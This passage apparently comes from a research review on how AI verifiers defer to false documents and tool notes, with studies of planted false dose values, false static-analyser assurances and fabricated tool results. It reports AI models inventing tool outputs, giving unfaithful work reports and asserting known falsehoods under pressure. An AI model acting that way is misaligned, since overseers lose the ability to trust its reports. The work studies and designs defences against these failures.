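Models were more likely to accept small errors in a document than large ones. In one question, the correct maximum daily dose was 30 mg and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This is a problem for fact-checking, because an outdated dose or a slightly wrong date usually looks plausible.

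Wu and colleagues also found that models were less likely to adopt a document's answer when they were confident in their own. But in the later *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source 94% to 100% of the time, and their certainty made almost no difference.

#### Newer models

Current models still follow false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. It kept only questions that every model usually answered correctly on its own, then added a document that argued for a wrong answer. The models usually chose the document's answer on every question set except FaithEval, whose false claims are easy to spot. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini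 and the open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in the answer a user would see.

The same five models also did writing tasks based on false documents, such as drafting a public leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

These tests did not ask the models to check the document, and a question with a document attached can look like a request to answer from it. A verifier with clear instructions might do better, but an instruction to verify is not always enough. In *FutureBench* (2026), o4-mini, a model from 2025, correctly named Xavier Becerra as President Biden's nominee for health secretary when it had no document. When it was given a document with a false name planted in it and a prompt called "Verify", it switched to the false name. The researchers asked the model for explanations in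 31 selected cases of this kind, and none of its explanations mentioned its earlier answer or a conflict.

A system can weigh the model's own answer against the retrieved one instead of always favoring one of them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) does this with an adjustable level of trust in the source. On one set of deliberately wrong facts, the method cut wrong answers given without a warning from 69.2% to 11.1% for a Qwen model and from 26.4% to 14.1% for a Llama model. It can't help when the model has no knowledge of its own, which is often the reason for searching.

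#### Sources that copy one another

A verifier may search again and find several pages that agree, but their agreement means little if they share an origin, and the matching answers alone don't show whether they do. Suppose each of three encyclopaedias has a 10% chance of giving the wrong year for Marie Curie's chemistry prize. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their editors worked independently, but 10% if two of them copied the third.

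In ClashEval, extra documents reduced the influence of a false one but also lowered overall accuracy. That protection should disappear if the extra documents repeat the same error. A verifier therefore has to trace documents to their earliest source, for example by comparing dates, wording and citations, instead of counting them.

### Assurances and alarms

A model often can't tell whether a document is wrong just by reading it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied an easier case, in which the model had everything it needed to check the tool's report. Models audited C and C++ functions for security flaws using notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each function came in a vulnerable and a patched version. The study used 916 such pairs, 11 model configurations from four companies, and 16,572 audits.

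For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, the notes state which checks protect it and which are missing. Liu and Gao kept the code the same and varied the notes:

- In the plain audit, the model received no notes.
- Three conditions used true notes, covering every operation, only those that the patch affected, or only other operations.
- In the false assurance condition, the notes claimed that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked.
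- In the false alarm condition, the notes claimed that a patched function lacked a check it contained.

One false assurance was that line 12 checked whether a number was negative. Line 12 only returned an error code, so the model could refute the assurance by reading that line.

True notes barely helped. Showing all of them raised accuracy by 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to +7. To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. The table gives the accuracy of the first four configurations:

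| Model | Vulnerable functions: true notes | Vulnerable functions: false assurance | Patched functions: true notes | Patched functions: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances also reduced detection of real flaws by 13 to 19 points in four of seven other models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations, and they sometimes raised it.

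Accuracy can hide deference in models that call nearly everything vulnerable. qwen-plus, for example, cleared only 31% of the patched functions with true notes, so a false alarm had little room to make it more suspicious. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = increase in "safe" verdicts from false assurances − increase in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms

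The asymmetry would be zero if models followed both kinds of note equally. For the seven further models, false assurances increased "safe" verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms *reduced* "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The average asymmetry was 16 points (confidence interval 10 to 24). Liu and Gao fixed the hypothesis and analysis before running these models, which makes the result more convincing, although they published the plan only later.

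#### Why models check alarms

An alarm that a check is missing prompts the model to look for the check, which it finds if the function is patched, while an assurance that the check exists gives the model a reason not to look. Consistent with this explanation, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its written answers to false alarms but only 28% of those to false assurances.

False assurances might also be harder to refute, since showing that a check is absent can take more work than pointing to one that exists. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually refute both kinds when asked. Difficulty still seems to play some part, because in 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the patched functions but only 36 of the vulnerable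 ones.

#### Checking the tool's claims separately

Rewording the notes did not reliably improve accuracy. When Liu and Gao presented each assurance as a claim to verify, deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but on new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note.

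A separate check worked better:

1. One call to the model takes the code and the tool's claims, and labels each claim confirmed, refuted or unclear, quoting the code that decides it.
2. A second call audits the function. It receives the remaining notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts.

On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without changing its accuracy with true notes. The gain for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, could be chance. In earlier tests with deepseek-chat, deleting the refuted claims without mentioning them helped only about half as much as listing them.

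The 12-point gain probably overstates how much deference the method removed. On the same new functions, deepseek-chat had done only 6 points worse with false assurances than with true notes, so the separate check more than made up the loss. Liu and Gao had placed each false assurance exactly where the function lacked a check, so a list of refuted claims also pointed to the flaw, which ordinary tool errors would seldom do.

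Most of the models ran without a reasoning stage, and all of them received each function without the rest of the program. An agent that can reason for longer and read the whole program might check more assurances, or it might encounter false assurances that are harder to refute.

### Reporting a check that never happened

Sometimes the verifier cites a tool result that does not exist. In an example from *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which classifies mistakes in diagnosing faults in cloud software, a model writes that it can't call its tools and will assume the log shows a refused connection. Its final answer then treats the imaginary log as one the model has read.

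The software around a model can prevent a tool from running. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 wrong runs by commercial models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written both a tool request and a final answer in the same reply. The software accepted the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. Switching Qwen2.5-14B from this software to the model's built-in calling format raised the share of its runs with tool calls from 61% to 93.5%.

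Training can cause it as well. In their other test, Yin and colleagues gave models no tools at all and asked for something that required one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use in two ways:

| Training | Invented a tool or its result | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without written reasoning | 41.4% | 0.28 |
| Written reasoning, then tool use | 90.2% | 0.45 |

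Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely linked to the reasoning step. That is plausible, but the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, so the two trained models differed in more than reasoning. The requests also named the missing tool, which may have suggested that it existed.

Explicitly telling the model not to use tools it wasn't given lowered the 90.2% rate only to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered its score on the tool-use task from 0.45 to 0.34. Stronger models typically invent tools less often. Qwen3-32B did so in only 5.1% of cases, or 8.8% with reasoning on.

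The problem persists. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37%), and three or more in 57. Some models are improving. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often asserts something it knows to be false when it is instructed to and judges the harm to be low.

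### Design rules that follow

The software should record each query, its full result, the time and the source, because a verifier's own account may include checks that never ran. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers created 50 runs in which a model extracted the right value from a technical datasheet but skipped either the document search or the cross-check. Checking the value caught none of these runs, while applying two simple rules to the call log caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on 207 other runs. The rules covered exactly the faults that the researchers had planted, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well they would catch others.

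A log shows that a tool ran, but not that its result affected the outcome. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Bastounis et al., 2026) suggests changing one assumption, constant or piece of data and rerunning the check. If the check still passes when the change should have made it fail, it never used that item. The paper also maps each claim to the evidence used to check it, so a reader can see which claims nobody has checked.

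When checking every claim is impractical, the verifier should start with assurances such as "all tests pass" or "this input is always valid". These can end an investigation, so the verifier should check each one before relying on it. The best-supported method is a separate model call, although the evidence comes mainly from one model.

The verifier also needs a "cannot tell" option. Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction that made Gemini write either "OK" or "FAILED" for the lookup before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. They fell only to 6.5% when the instruction told Gemini to verify the result but didn't specify how to report failure. The "FAILED" line also lets ordinary software detect failed lookups.

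For factual claims, a report should count failed searches separately from searches that found nothing, and state the database's coverage.

The option to answer "cannot tell" may help less when a verifier has to detect gaps in its own knowledge. Mahmud's hardware reviewers had to do this and almost never abstained, whereas Gemini only had to detect that the requested value was missing from the result it was given.
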